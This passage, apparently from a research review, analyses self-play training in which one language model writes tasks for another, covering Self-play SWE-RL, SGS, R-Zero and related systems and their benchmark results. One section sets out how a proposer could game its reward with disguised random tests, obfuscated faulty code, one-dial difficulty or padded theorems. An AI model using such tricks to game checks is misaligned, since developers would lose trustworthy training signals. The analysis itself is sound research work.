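The last check stops a proposer from reaching the minimum size with irrelevant edits. It also excludes some closely connected bugs in which both damaged files matter, a side effect that Wei and colleagues don't discuss. If every failing time-zone test needs both files, restoring either one alone fixes none of the tests, and the training code rejects the bug.

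The first check requires the test files to already exist in the project, so Self-play SWE-RL still relies on human developers, who have in effect written the standard of correctness. It saves the work of finding those tests and describing bugs, but it would have little to work with in a project with poor tests.

### Repairing the bug, and failing usefully

The solver works on the damaged project with the weakened tests. The training code first deletes the version history so that the solver can't look up the original code. The solver's prompt contains the test patch in reverse, which shows the missing tests that a repair has to satisfy. The prompt includes no description of the problem in ordinary language. In the example, the solver would see what the library should return for various time zones and would have to rebuild the code that produces those results.

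When the solver submits a repair, the training code applies it to a new copy of the damaged project. It then restores the original test files, so that the solver can't pass by editing them, and runs the script. The rewards are the ones described earlier, with the proposer earning the most for bugs that the solver repairs only occasionally.

Failed repairs can become new tasks. Suppose the solver rebuilds the time-zone code but gets daylight saving time wrong. The training code then gives the project back to the solver in that state, with a fresh prompt. Wei and colleagues call a bug made this way a higher-order bug. It is plausible code with a mistake in it, much like the bugs developers make by accident, whereas deleted code always leaves the solver to write the missing part again. The process stops after one such step because further steps would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

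In these second attempts, the solver's failed repair becomes part of its next task. These mistakes make the tasks more varied, but the solver still receives −1 for each failed repair, however instructive it turns out to be.

### A gain on two flawed benchmarks

Wei and colleagues trained Meta's openly available 32B Code World Model, starting from a checkpoint taken before reinforcement learning. Training ran for 150 steps on 512 H100 processors, 448 of which only generated attempts. They then tested the model on real issues from software projects, with one attempt per issue.

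The score rose by 10.4 points on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (about 52 more solved) and by 7.8 points on 731 issues from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set (about 57 more). Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language. The solver never saw such descriptions in self-play, so the improvement does not come only from practice at one format.

These gains are relative to the starting checkpoint. A more demanding baseline is a second model trained for the same number of steps on the same software, but with human-written issues and their tests. Self-play stayed ahead of this baseline throughout training on both benchmarks. Wei and colleagues show the margin only in a graph, and they estimate a standard error of about 2 points for a comparison on SWE-bench Verified. The gain over the starting model is about five times that, so noise is unlikely to explain it. The lead over the model trained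 on human data is less certain, although its consistency across many checkpoints and both benchmarks supports it.

They conclude that self-generated tasks provide richer training signals than human-engineered ones. That may be true, but the advantage could come largely from more varied practice, since self-play can produce many different bugs from a single project.

Both benchmarks lost credibility in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported growing contamination (models had seen the problems or their solutions in training) and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,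 estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The Decoder also reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the project's history. Wei and colleagues block this shortcut during training.

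The faults cast more doubt on the claim that self-play made the model 10.4 points better at repairing software than on the ranking of the two methods. The self-play model and the baseline started from the same checkpoint and faced the same faulty tasks, and an impossible task gives neither an advantage. Contamination is a bigger problem, because reinforcement learning might help a model recall solutions it has already seen, but this could happen with both models.

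### What frontier developers have disclosed

Researchers at Meta worked on Self-Challenging Agents, Dr. Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, and Search Self-Play comes from an Alibaba team that builds applications of the company's Qwen models. All four papers describe research experiments, and none reports that a released product was trained this way.

The Code World Model is a useful case because Meta has published its training recipe. The released model was trained with reinforcement learning on software tasks that came with issue descriptions and tests, and Wei and colleagues modelled their human-data baseline on that stage. They ran self-play as an alternative to it, starting from the checkpoint just before that stage.

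Less is known about the most capable commercial models. Lu and colleagues name OpenAI's Deep Research, xAI's Grok-3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher as strong search agents whose training details "remain opaque". As of October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published its own account of training a production model with a proposer–solver loop. Some may well use one privately, since several have the computing power and clearly need new tasks. A general reference to synthetic data or self-improvement would not be enough to show this, because a company can generate tasks automatically without rewarding the model that writes them. The company would have to say that it also trained the task-writing model on the solver's results.

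## How a proposer can earn its reward without teaching the solver

A proposer rewarded according to how often the solver succeeds can earn that reward without setting useful tasks. In an appendix to the Self-play SWE-RL paper, Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough proposer could hold the solve rate at the value that earns the most reward, whatever the solver did. The solver would then learn nothing useful, and self-play would stop making progress. They contrast this with Go and chess, where they expect enough self-play and a large enough model to produce superhuman skill.

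### Tests that pass at random

With eight attempts per task, the proposer earns most when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. If the proposer can write the test that grades the solver's repair, it could write one that ignores the repair and passes at random 26% of the time. Good and bad repairs would then be equally likely to pass, and the proposer would earn the highest expected reward its rule allows.

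Running the test twice would often expose its randomness, but the proposer could disguise it. The test could calculate a number from the text of the repaired code and pass the code if the number fell in the lowest 26% of the possible range. The same code would always get the same result, while different repairs would get unrelated results. If the undamaged code had to pass, the test could make an exception for its exact text. The trick works only if the solver's attempts differ, because eight identical repairs would all pass or all fail.

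If the proposer can't change the tests, it could hide the randomness in the software. It would add a bug that sometimes returns a wrong result, then rewrite the whole project to make it unreadable. A solver that couldn't find the bug would do best to leave the code unchanged.

Wei and colleagues call such strategies dominant, meaning they are the proposer's best choice whatever the solver does. In a footnote, they concede that the hidden fault doesn't strictly qualify, because the solver could break the project further and lower the solve rate below the target, though it would lose reward by doing so.

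### Longer and longer multiplications

Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer, which sets valid tasks of one kind and adjusts a single feature to control their difficulty. It doesn't need to tamper with anything. In their example, the proposer sets long multiplication problems and varies the length of the numbers.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² steps, one for each pair of digits, and the solver has the same small chance of a mistake at each step. With a 4% error rate per step, the solver multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.96³⁶, about 23%. If training halves the error rate, its success rate at six digits rises to 48%, so the proposer moves to eight digits. The table continues the example, assuming the proposer always chooses the length that earns it the most reward under the Absolute Zero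 rule.

| Round | Solver's error rate per step | Success at the previous length | New length | Success at the new length | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | – | 6 digits | 23% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2% | 48% | 8 digits | 27% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1% | 53% | 12 digits | 24% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 49% | 16 digits | 28% | 0.65 |

By the fourth round, the solver makes an eighth as many mistakes per step of multiplication, but it has practised nothing else. At some point its error rate will stop falling, and the proposer can then keep setting problems of the same length and earning 0.65 while the solver learns nothing.

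Chaining tasks together has the same effect. If the solver succeeds at each of three independent tasks 64% of the time, it completes all three 26% of the time. Once its success rate on each task reaches 80%, the proposer can chain six tasks to bring the overall rate back to 26%.

Varied tasks of the right difficulty would earn just as much as multiplication, but a proposer can control difficulty more precisely by adjusting a single setting. If its varied tasks were split equally among success rates of 10%, 25% and 50%, its reward would average 0.54, compared with 0.65 for a proposer that always hit the target. Training could therefore narrow the range of tasks even though the reward rule doesn't include variety.

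### What the checks block

The strategies need different amounts of freedom, and the existing validity checks stop some of them.

| Strategy | Freedom it needs | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly random test | Control over marking | Blocked, because fixed code compares the results | Harder, because the training code restores the original test files |
| Disguised random test | Control over marking, and access to the solver's answer | Possible in abduction tasks | Harder, for the same reason |
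| Random fault in unreadable code | Freedom to rewrite a large project | Doesn't apply to short, separate programs | Harder, because every changed file must contribute to the failures |
| One difficulty dial | Freedom to write valid tasks | Allowed | Allowed |

The three checks that Zhao and colleagues apply to each program stop most openly random ones, but a program could pass all three and still leave the solver guessing. In an abduction task, the solver sees the proposer's program and an output, and has to find an input that makes the program return that output. Suppose the program scrambles a whole number through many multiplications and remainders, then returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the solver can't follow the scrambling, each guess has about a one in four chance of being right, which is almost exactly the proposer's target. Neither paper discusses this case.

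In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer can't replace the original test files with random ones, but it writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their output. Either could report random failures, and the published list of checks doesn't include running the tests a second time to see whether the results agree. The check on individual files makes the hidden fault harder to plant, because the proposer would have to put part of the fault in every file it made unreadable.

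Wei and colleagues doubt that a proposer would find these strategies in practice. They write that even a superintelligent proposer might be unable to design them without an "awareness of its own setting". A random test earns reward only because the training code samples several attempts and favours a particular solve rate, and the published prompts include neither fact. The proposer does have some information about its setting, because the prompts state that its bugs "will serve as training data for a bug-fixing AI system".

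A proposer's ignorance of the solve rate protects better against the random test than against the difficulty dial. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model writes, and such a model is unlikely to write a test that passes 26% of the time. But it could easily write slightly longer multiplications as ordinary variations, and the updates would reinforce whichever lengths earned the most reward, even if the model didn't understand why.

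### Dull bugs are not always exploitation

Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theory and don't report any in their own training runs. Researchers have observed cruder failures, only some of which exploit the reward. A proposer exploits its reward when training moves it towards tasks that earn more but teach less. It can also lose variety without exploiting the reward, because it keeps producing its most likely outputs and nothing in the reward discourages this.

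In Self-play SWE-RL, a plain prompt produced one-line bugs, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which look more like a loss of variety. A bug that the solver always repaired earned the proposer −0.8, so the reward discouraged the easiest of these edits. The one-line bugs were probably just the model's default idea of a bug. The solver still improved, but less than when Wei and colleagues prompted for large deletions. Mixing large deletions with reversals of past changes worked best.

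Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary language. The descriptions copied the test changes, made little sense or repeated the same patterns. They blame the 32B model's limited language ability and a reward that didn't encourage quality or variety.

### Theorems full of "or"

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford trained two copies of a 7B model, one as proposer and one as solver, on 3,323 theorems written for the proof checker Lean 4. For every theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler one that might help. The solver then attempted each original and new theorem eight times.

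The proposer's difficulty reward was 1 − s, or zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. When this was the whole reward, the conclusions of the proposer's theorems grew to nearly ten times the normal length after about 4 million generated responses. The share of conclusions containing an "or" rose to almost 100%, compared with less than 10% in the original set.

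Bailey and colleagues regard this as exploitation of the solve-rate reward. Their results support that reading. The proposer was also producing many more theorems that the solver could train on, yet the solver proved fewer of the original theorems than in a run that discouraged such conclusions. They don't test why "or" was so useful. A likely reason is that "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so the proposer can change a statement's difficulty by adding clauses without adding useful mathematics.

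Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third copy of the model as a judge, which they call the Guide. It gives each new theorem a relevance score from 0 to 5, a complexity score from 0 to 4, and a redundancy score of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. The total is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0, and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the total 0 automatically. The proposer's reward is this total multiplied by the difficulty reward. A fairly relevant theorem (4) with low complexity (1) and no redundancy would score 6 out of 8. A theorem with a long list of unrelated alternatives would score nothing, however relevant it was.

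With the Guide, the conclusions stayed close to those of the original theorems in length and in the share containing an "or". The rubric partly guarantees this, because Bailey and colleagues wrote it after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the generated theorems, and they told the Guide to mark those flaws down. The rubric is stricter about tidiness than about relevance, since an unrelated but clean theorem can score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, half the maximum. A proposer might therefore find another kind of useless theorem that the Guide accepts. The Guide doesn't learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect it would have to for the hardest problems.

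The Guide improved the solver modestly. Curves fitted to the results predict that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the original theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Refitting the main curve to random halves of its data moved the prediction by about 1.1 points, so the gap is not much larger than the uncertainty, but the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training. Even without the Guide, self-play clearly beat reinforcement learning that used only the original theorems, so the bad theorems wasted effort but did not stop progress.

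With the Guide, the 7B model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671B model from the same family did in four attempts at each. But the small model had trained on these theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at many of them, which makes the result less surprising.

### The same question in different words

A proposer can also repeat itself without triggering a penalty for repetition. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in R-Zero, the two-copy system it builds on. R-Zero measures similarity by shared sequences of words, and only between questions in the current batch, so its proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording a question or reusing one from an earlier round.

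Their examples include three versions of one question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. One begins "Find the number of ways" and the others use different forms of "How many ways". Another group asks for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, respectively. The answer is 3 when the divisors are 3, 4 and 5, and 20 when they are 5, 7 and 11, but the same method solves both.

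Over R-Zero's training, the repetition penalty fell while repetition rose. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because GPT-4o was told to count questions as duplicates if they use the same core method, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The stock of earlier questions also grows each round, which makes a close match more likely.

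In R-Zero, the proposer can exploit the repetition penalty by rewording a question, which lowers the measured repetition but not the real repetition. It can also return to questions from earlier rounds, which reduces variety without exploiting the penalty, because R-Zero never compares questions across rounds.

Li and colleagues' system, R-Diverse, changes both how questions are compared and which questions they are compared with. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names, and a second model converts the function into a list of numbers. Questions that use the same method should then have similar lists even if their stories differ. R-Diverse also stores questions from earlier rounds, and it penalises a new question if its similarity to the closest stored question is above 0.5 or its average similarity to all of them is above 0.25.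 For example, a question with a closest match of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.2 from a difficulty reward that is at most 0.5 in this version of the formula.

In R-Diverse, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The next table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 → round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 → round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 → 42.9 | 50.7 → 52.6 |
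| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 → 53.1 | 55.4 → 56.5 |

R-Zero lost nearly all of its gain on the smaller model, but much less on the larger one. Repetition may not be the only cause, because R-Zero also trains on majority answers, which can be wrong. On the smaller model, R-Diverse's average fell by 3.0 points without the memory penalty and by 2.1 without the comparison of methods. Both drops are what we would expect if repetition does harm, but they come from single scores. Between the second and fourth rounds, R-Diverse's score on AIME 2025 rose from 2.2% to 16.0%, and that change alone was enough to raise the seven-benchmark average by 2 points.

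A steady solve rate does not show that a proposer's questions are varied. In each of R-Diverse's five rounds, the solver from the previous round correctly answered between 47.0% and 50.5% of a sample of new questions, judged against labels from GPT-4o. A proposer that makes its questions harder as the solver improves should produce steady rates like these, but so could one that keeps writing similar questions.

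### Real source material and limits on training

Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents. They also suggest keeping the proposer close to the strategy in its original instructions, so that it learns to pass the checks and judge difficulty without becoming too narrowly focused.

SGS provides the best evidence for using real material. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the target theorems, the proposer still wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver, but self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. Removing only the Guide preserved most of the benefit, so the target theorems appear to have mattered more than the Guide. However, the experiment is biased towards using targets because it measures success on those same theorems. The variety of the material may matter too. When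 Wei and colleagues trained on only 23 software projects, chosen from those in their benchmarks, they did no better than with a larger set of other projects.

Limiting the proposer's training can also limit how much the solver learns. When Bailey and colleagues froze the proposer, training couldn't make its theorems degenerate, but the solver soon mastered them and had fewer left to learn from. The solver did better than with reinforcement learning alone, but worse than when the proposer was trained without the Guide. In this experiment, a proposer that partly exploited its reward was more useful than one that couldn't adapt. No comparison yet shows how much proposer training is best.

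Another option is to stop rewarding difficulty. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the proposer only for valid bugs worked almost as well as a reward that also included the solve rate. Dropping the solve rate would remove the incentive to hold it at a target, though a proposer could still earn the full reward with repetitive bugs.

### Whether to run self-play to its optimum

Wei and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-play should stop well before the proposer has fully explored the rules. They are especially wary of using it to improve a model's ordinary language, because two copies of a model can communicate well in ways that people wouldn't use or accept. Their example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The optimal strategy is to accept any positive amount, but people often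 refuse offers they consider unfair.

Their own training hasn't tested where to stop. They report that instability, in the form of gibberish outputs, prevented them from scaling it further.

Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic. They say the Absolute Zero loop can be "repeated indefinitely" and call it a promising step towards superhuman reasoning. They argue that feedback from a real environment helps prevent the reward hacking that affects neural reward models. This is a good reason to trust the solver's reward, since the interpreter can check whether an answer is right. It is a weaker reason to trust the proposer's reward, because a task such as a long multiplication can have a checkable answer and still teach the solver little.

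In the SGS experiments, the proposer drifted towards useless theorems when its reward depended only on the solve rate, even though Lean checks proofs strictly. Bailey and colleagues say they saw this partly because they trained for longer than earlier groups, so a short run without visible exploitation is weak evidence that a longer one would be safe.

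## Training when no program checks the task or the answer

An interpreter or a proof checker prevents wrong answers from earning reward, though it can't stop a proposer from setting useless tasks. Most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. A system that invents requests for advice, or maths problems in words, needs another source of judgement. If that judgement comes from the model itself, the proposer and solver can settle on the same mistake.

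### How R-Zero labels its own questions

Huang and colleagues released R-Zero in August 2025. It starts with two copies of one base model, which take turns to train with GRPO. The proposer's prompt asks for a new competition-style maths problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. One round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the *majority-vote label*. The share of answers that match this label takes the place of the solve rate in the proposer's reward, which is highest at one half.
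2. The proposer, now fixed, writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the training code keeps a question only if three to seven of the answers match the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. It writes five answers to each and earns 1 for every answer that matches the stored label.

The next round begins with both updated models. The proposer's prompt also calls for a final answer, but the published algorithm doesn't use that answer.

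The filter is meant to keep questions that have correct labels and that the solver can still learn from, but these aims conflict. If nine of ten answers agree, the label is probably right, but the solver has little left to learn. If only three agree, the solver could learn more, but the label is a guess that the other seven answers contradict. R-Zero discards the questions with the least agreement and also those with the most, even though the latter have the labels most likely to be right.

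### How a wrong majority wins

Suppose the proposer generates a task to count the zeros at the end of 100!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100. The correct answer is 24. Each zero needs a factor of 5, and the 20 multiples of 5 in the range supply one each, while 25, 50, 75 and 100 each supply a second. It is easy to get 20 by mistake by overlooking these second factors.

The solver answers 20, 20, 20, 24 and 24. For simplicity, these five answers both set the label and train the solver. The label is 20, and the average reward is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.49. Each answer of 20 has an advantage of +0.82 and each answer of 24 has −1.22, so the update makes the right answer, 24, less likely.

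A majority vote amplifies the solver's existing tendency, whether right or wrong. If the solver is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority of five answers is right only 32% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The proposer's reward doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. In this example, the reward is 1 − 2|0.6 − ½| = 0.8, the highest possible with five answers. The next table adds a question about the chance of drawing two red balls from a bag of three red and two blue balls. The chance is 3/10 if the first ball stays out of the bag and 9/25 if it goes back in, but the question doesn't specify which.

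| Question | Five answers | Label | Is the label right? | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros at the end of 100! | 20, 20, 20, 24, 24 | 20 | No | 0.8 |
| Two red balls | 3/10, 3/10, 3/10, 9/25, 9/25 | 3/10 | The question has two answers | 0.8 |
| A clear question that the solver has mastered | Five identical answers | The shared answer | Yes | 0 |

As the solver gets better at clear questions, its answers to them agree more often, so the proposer gets less reward for writing them. Better reasoning doesn't help with the ball question, because the question leaves out information needed to answer it. Training on the label might teach the solver to prefer one reading, but the proposer can then leave out something else. The reward therefore favours ambiguous questions more as the solver improves, even if the proposer isn't trying to confuse it.

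The filter removes ambiguous questions whose answers show little agreement, but it keeps questions whose answers split about evenly, and an ambiguous question with two readings can produce that split.

Errors can also become permanent. Once the solver always answers 20 to the first question, the proposer earns no reward for asking it and the filter drops it, so no later round corrects the mistake. *CoVerRL* calls this the "consensus trap", in which training for self-consistency reduces the variety of answers until the model confidently repeats systematic errors. To avoid this, *CoVerRL* has one model alternate between answering and checking. The majority vote provides noisy labels for training the checker, which learns to filter out answers that are consistent but wrong.

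### R-Zero's gains and its falling label accuracy

R-Zero improved every model that Huang and colleagues tried. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks for the Qwen3 base models. The figures for the largest model come from their project page, which only gives results up to round three.

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
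| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – |

The smallest model gained the most, 10.6 points, but peaked after one round. The 4B model improved for three rounds and then declined. Two models descended from Llama, OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B, gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points.

The maths practice also raised scores on general reasoning benchmarks, but the size of the gain is unclear. For the 4B model, the paper's table implies a gain of 4.8 points, while the table on the project page implies 7.9. Most of the difference comes from the starting score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, which is 50.6 in the paper and 37.4 on the project page.

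The comparison with human data is more encouraging. Training the 4B base model with GRPO on human-labelled maths problems gave an average score of 49.0, about the same as R-Zero reached without those problems. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human data gave 51.3. On the 8B model, the same sequence gave 56.8, compared with 53.2 for human data alone.

Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third. A check against Google's Gemini found lower accuracy, which fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds for the 4B model. Both checks rely on the reference model being right and each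 question having one answer, so they count some ambiguous questions as labelling errors.

Huang and colleagues doubt that incorrect labels are the main cause of the eventual decline, because the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. They suggest that training a model only on its own output may also reduce its variety and amplify its biases.

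Their comparison probably overstates the gap. The labels listed for a round appear to be the ones used to train the solver in that round. If so, the 0.6B model peaked on labels that were 70.6% correct and declined on the next set, which were 53.4% correct. The 4B model declined on labels that were 42.2% correct. There is still no single threshold, but 53.4% and 42.2% are much closer than 70.6% and 48.8%, so label errors remain a plausible part of the explanation.

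As described earlier, Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen2.5 models improved even when the reward favoured incorrect answers. This is one possible explanation for how a model can improve when half its labels are wrong. R-Zero's gains on Qwen3 could come partly from the same effect, and the much smaller gains on the OctoThinker models are consistent with this.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which one model plays both roles. The next table compares it with the standard system on the 4B model. Gemini checked the labels.

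| Round | Maths score, two copies | Correct labels, two copies | Maths score, shared weights | Correct labels, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The shared model peaked after one round, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Solver training might also have changed the proposer's weights in a way that made its questions worse, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Separate copies also did better than shared weights in the PasoDoble comparison.

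### Seven combinations of reward and gate

R-Zero's filter depends on the solver's own answers, so its results can't show whether bad questions or bad labels do more harm. *Survive or Collapse*, from May 2026, varies the two separately. A single Qwen3-4B-Base model writes short Python programs and predicts what they print. The experiment changes three settings:

- The proposer always earns 1 − s, but the training code measures s against either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself claims.
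- The solver earns either 1 for matching the interpreter's output or an agreement reward, which is the share of its 16 answers that give the same result. If 12 answers agree, each of those 12 earns 0.75.
- With the data gate on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and produces the same output twice, much like Absolute Zero's validity checks. With the gate off, any proposal that the training code can parse gets in.

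The experiment then repeats these combinations in a tiny language that the model hasn't seen before. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A typical expression is ADD(x, MUL(x, y)), which equals 15 when x is 3 and y is 4. Every accepted expression has exactly one whole-number result.

The table gives final accuracy. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the small language.

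| Reference for the proposer's reward | What earns the solver reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Correct output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Correct output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Correct output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
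| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

For this model, ensuring that each task had a stable answer mattered far more than giving the solver feedback on its answers. With the gate on, a solver trained without feedback on whether its answers were right came within four points of one trained with it, but every Python run fell below 0.01 when the gate was off.

Without the gate, rewards for correct outputs fail in Python because some programs have no fixed output. For example, a program that prints the set {"a", "b", "c"} may list the letters in a different order each time it runs. As such programs fill the pool, the reward stops measuring skill.

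The small language has no such programs, so even without the gate, the interpreter's output was a reliable answer to whatever the proposer wrote. This is why solvers rewarded for correct outputs did not collapse there, but they didn't clearly improve either. The test has 150 questions, so a score near 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.04, and both 0.50 and 0.58 are consistent with no change. Even the gains with the gate on are only about two standard errors.

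Solvers rewarded for agreement failed in both languages when the gate was off, so ambiguous outputs can't be the whole explanation. If a solver answered 0 to every question, all 16 answers would agree and earn the full reward. Every advantage would then be zero, so no later update would correct it. In the two Python runs with this reward and no gate, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. By then, the solver was earning almost the full reward for answers that were almost all wrong.

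### Why a truth-checked proposer made things worse

The two runs with an agreement reward and no gate differed only in the reference against which the proposer's tasks were measured. In Python, the solver collapsed sooner when that reference was the interpreter than when it was the proposer's own claims. *Survive or Collapse* calls this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox".

The paper's explanation is that the interpreter-based reward leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs. The solver can easily give the same answer to such a program every time, even if that answer is wrong. Because the solver's reward depends only on agreement among its answers, and not on the interpreter's results, clean programs make it easier for the solver to earn reward by settling on a wrong answer.

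This explanation can't be complete, because with the gate on, all the programs ran reliably and the same pair of rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67. Clean tasks seem to speed up a collapse that something else has started. The evidence is also thin. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox is only about how fast the runs collapsed, and in the small language the run with the truth-checked proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

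### How much can the gate leak?

The next experiment used the proposer's own claims and the agreement reward, and let through a fraction ε of the rejected programs. Because ε is a fraction of the failures, the share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many programs fail. If half the programs failed, letting through 40% of those would make about 29% of the new tasks bad.

| Leak, ε | What happened |
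|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy on the output-prediction test was 0.674 |
| 0.05 | Accuracy was still 0.668, but the gap between agreement and correctness on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 0.20 | Accuracy was 0.651 |
| 0.40 | Accuracy fell to 0.004, while an average that included other kinds of task stayed slightly above its starting level |
| 0.70 | The broader average also fell below its starting level, from 0.316 to 0.305 |

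At a 40% leak, someone watching only the broader average would have missed that the model could no longer do the task it was practising. The gap on the training tasks showed the problem much earlier, but measuring it requires correct answers, which a system like R-Zero doesn't have.

A leak that starts later in training can also do harm. One run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of the failures through. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run with no leak. Yet a 5% leak from the start had hardly lowered accuracy. Early exposure seems unlikely to protect the model, so the difference probably reflects how much single runs vary. For the same reason, the exact thresholds are unreliable.

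All these results come from one 4B model trained for at most 700 steps, with eight prompts per role at each step. A larger model might write fewer bad programs or be harder to push into a shared error. The gate also has to run each program, so it can't be used on tasks that aren't programs, where it is most needed. For example, it can't detect that the question about the balls has two answers.

### Taking the answer from a document

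In SPICE, Liu and colleagues take each answer from a document given only to the proposer. Suppose an article about factorials states that 100! ends in 24 zeros. The proposer can use 24 as the correct answer even if the solver answers 20 four times out of five. R-Zero would instead use 20, because it takes the solver's majority answer as correct.

The protection depends on the proposer reading the document correctly. It could misunderstand the passage, write a question that makes sense only alongside it, or rely on a mistaken belief it shares with the solver. The document might also be wrong. But these errors come from outside the solver's vote, so they don't automatically become more common as the solver grows more confident.

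SPICE's gain of about nine points on Qwen3-4B-Base is good evidence that documents can replace an interpreter in a short training run, but it doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* introduces R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's loop but adds human-written examples to the proposer's prompt. It trains the solver on a medium-difficulty mixture of tasks written by humans and tasks generated by the proposer.

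### A quality score in Language Self-Play

Documents can settle factual questions, but many requests have no single right answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a *reward model*, a network trained to score how much people would like a response. One Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model plays both proposer and solver. The solver is trained to raise V, the average score of its answers to a request, while the proposer receives −V as its reward and so is trained to lower that score. No filter removes impossible requests.

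After 500 iterations, one of the proposer's requests was a sensible question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,500, one was for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The requests had become harder, but probably not more useful. The solver could also exploit the score. In some experiments with another reward model, it answered most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful.

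Kuba and colleagues therefore add a self-assigned quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model awards up to seven points, for example for a clear request and a complete, well-written answer. With Q as the average quality score, the two rewards become:

- solver: V + Q on average;
- proposer: −V + Q.

The rewards add up to 2Q, so both roles now benefit from clear requests with good answers. But the proposer's reward is highest when the frozen copy gives an answer a high score and the reward model gives it a low one. This may happen because the request was demanding and the solver handled it fairly well, or because one of the two models scored the answer wrongly.

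Neither judge changes during training, so the solver and proposer can't get an error rewarded just by agreeing on it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also discourages meaningless requests. But nothing checks facts, so a wrong answer that both judges score highly will earn a high reward.

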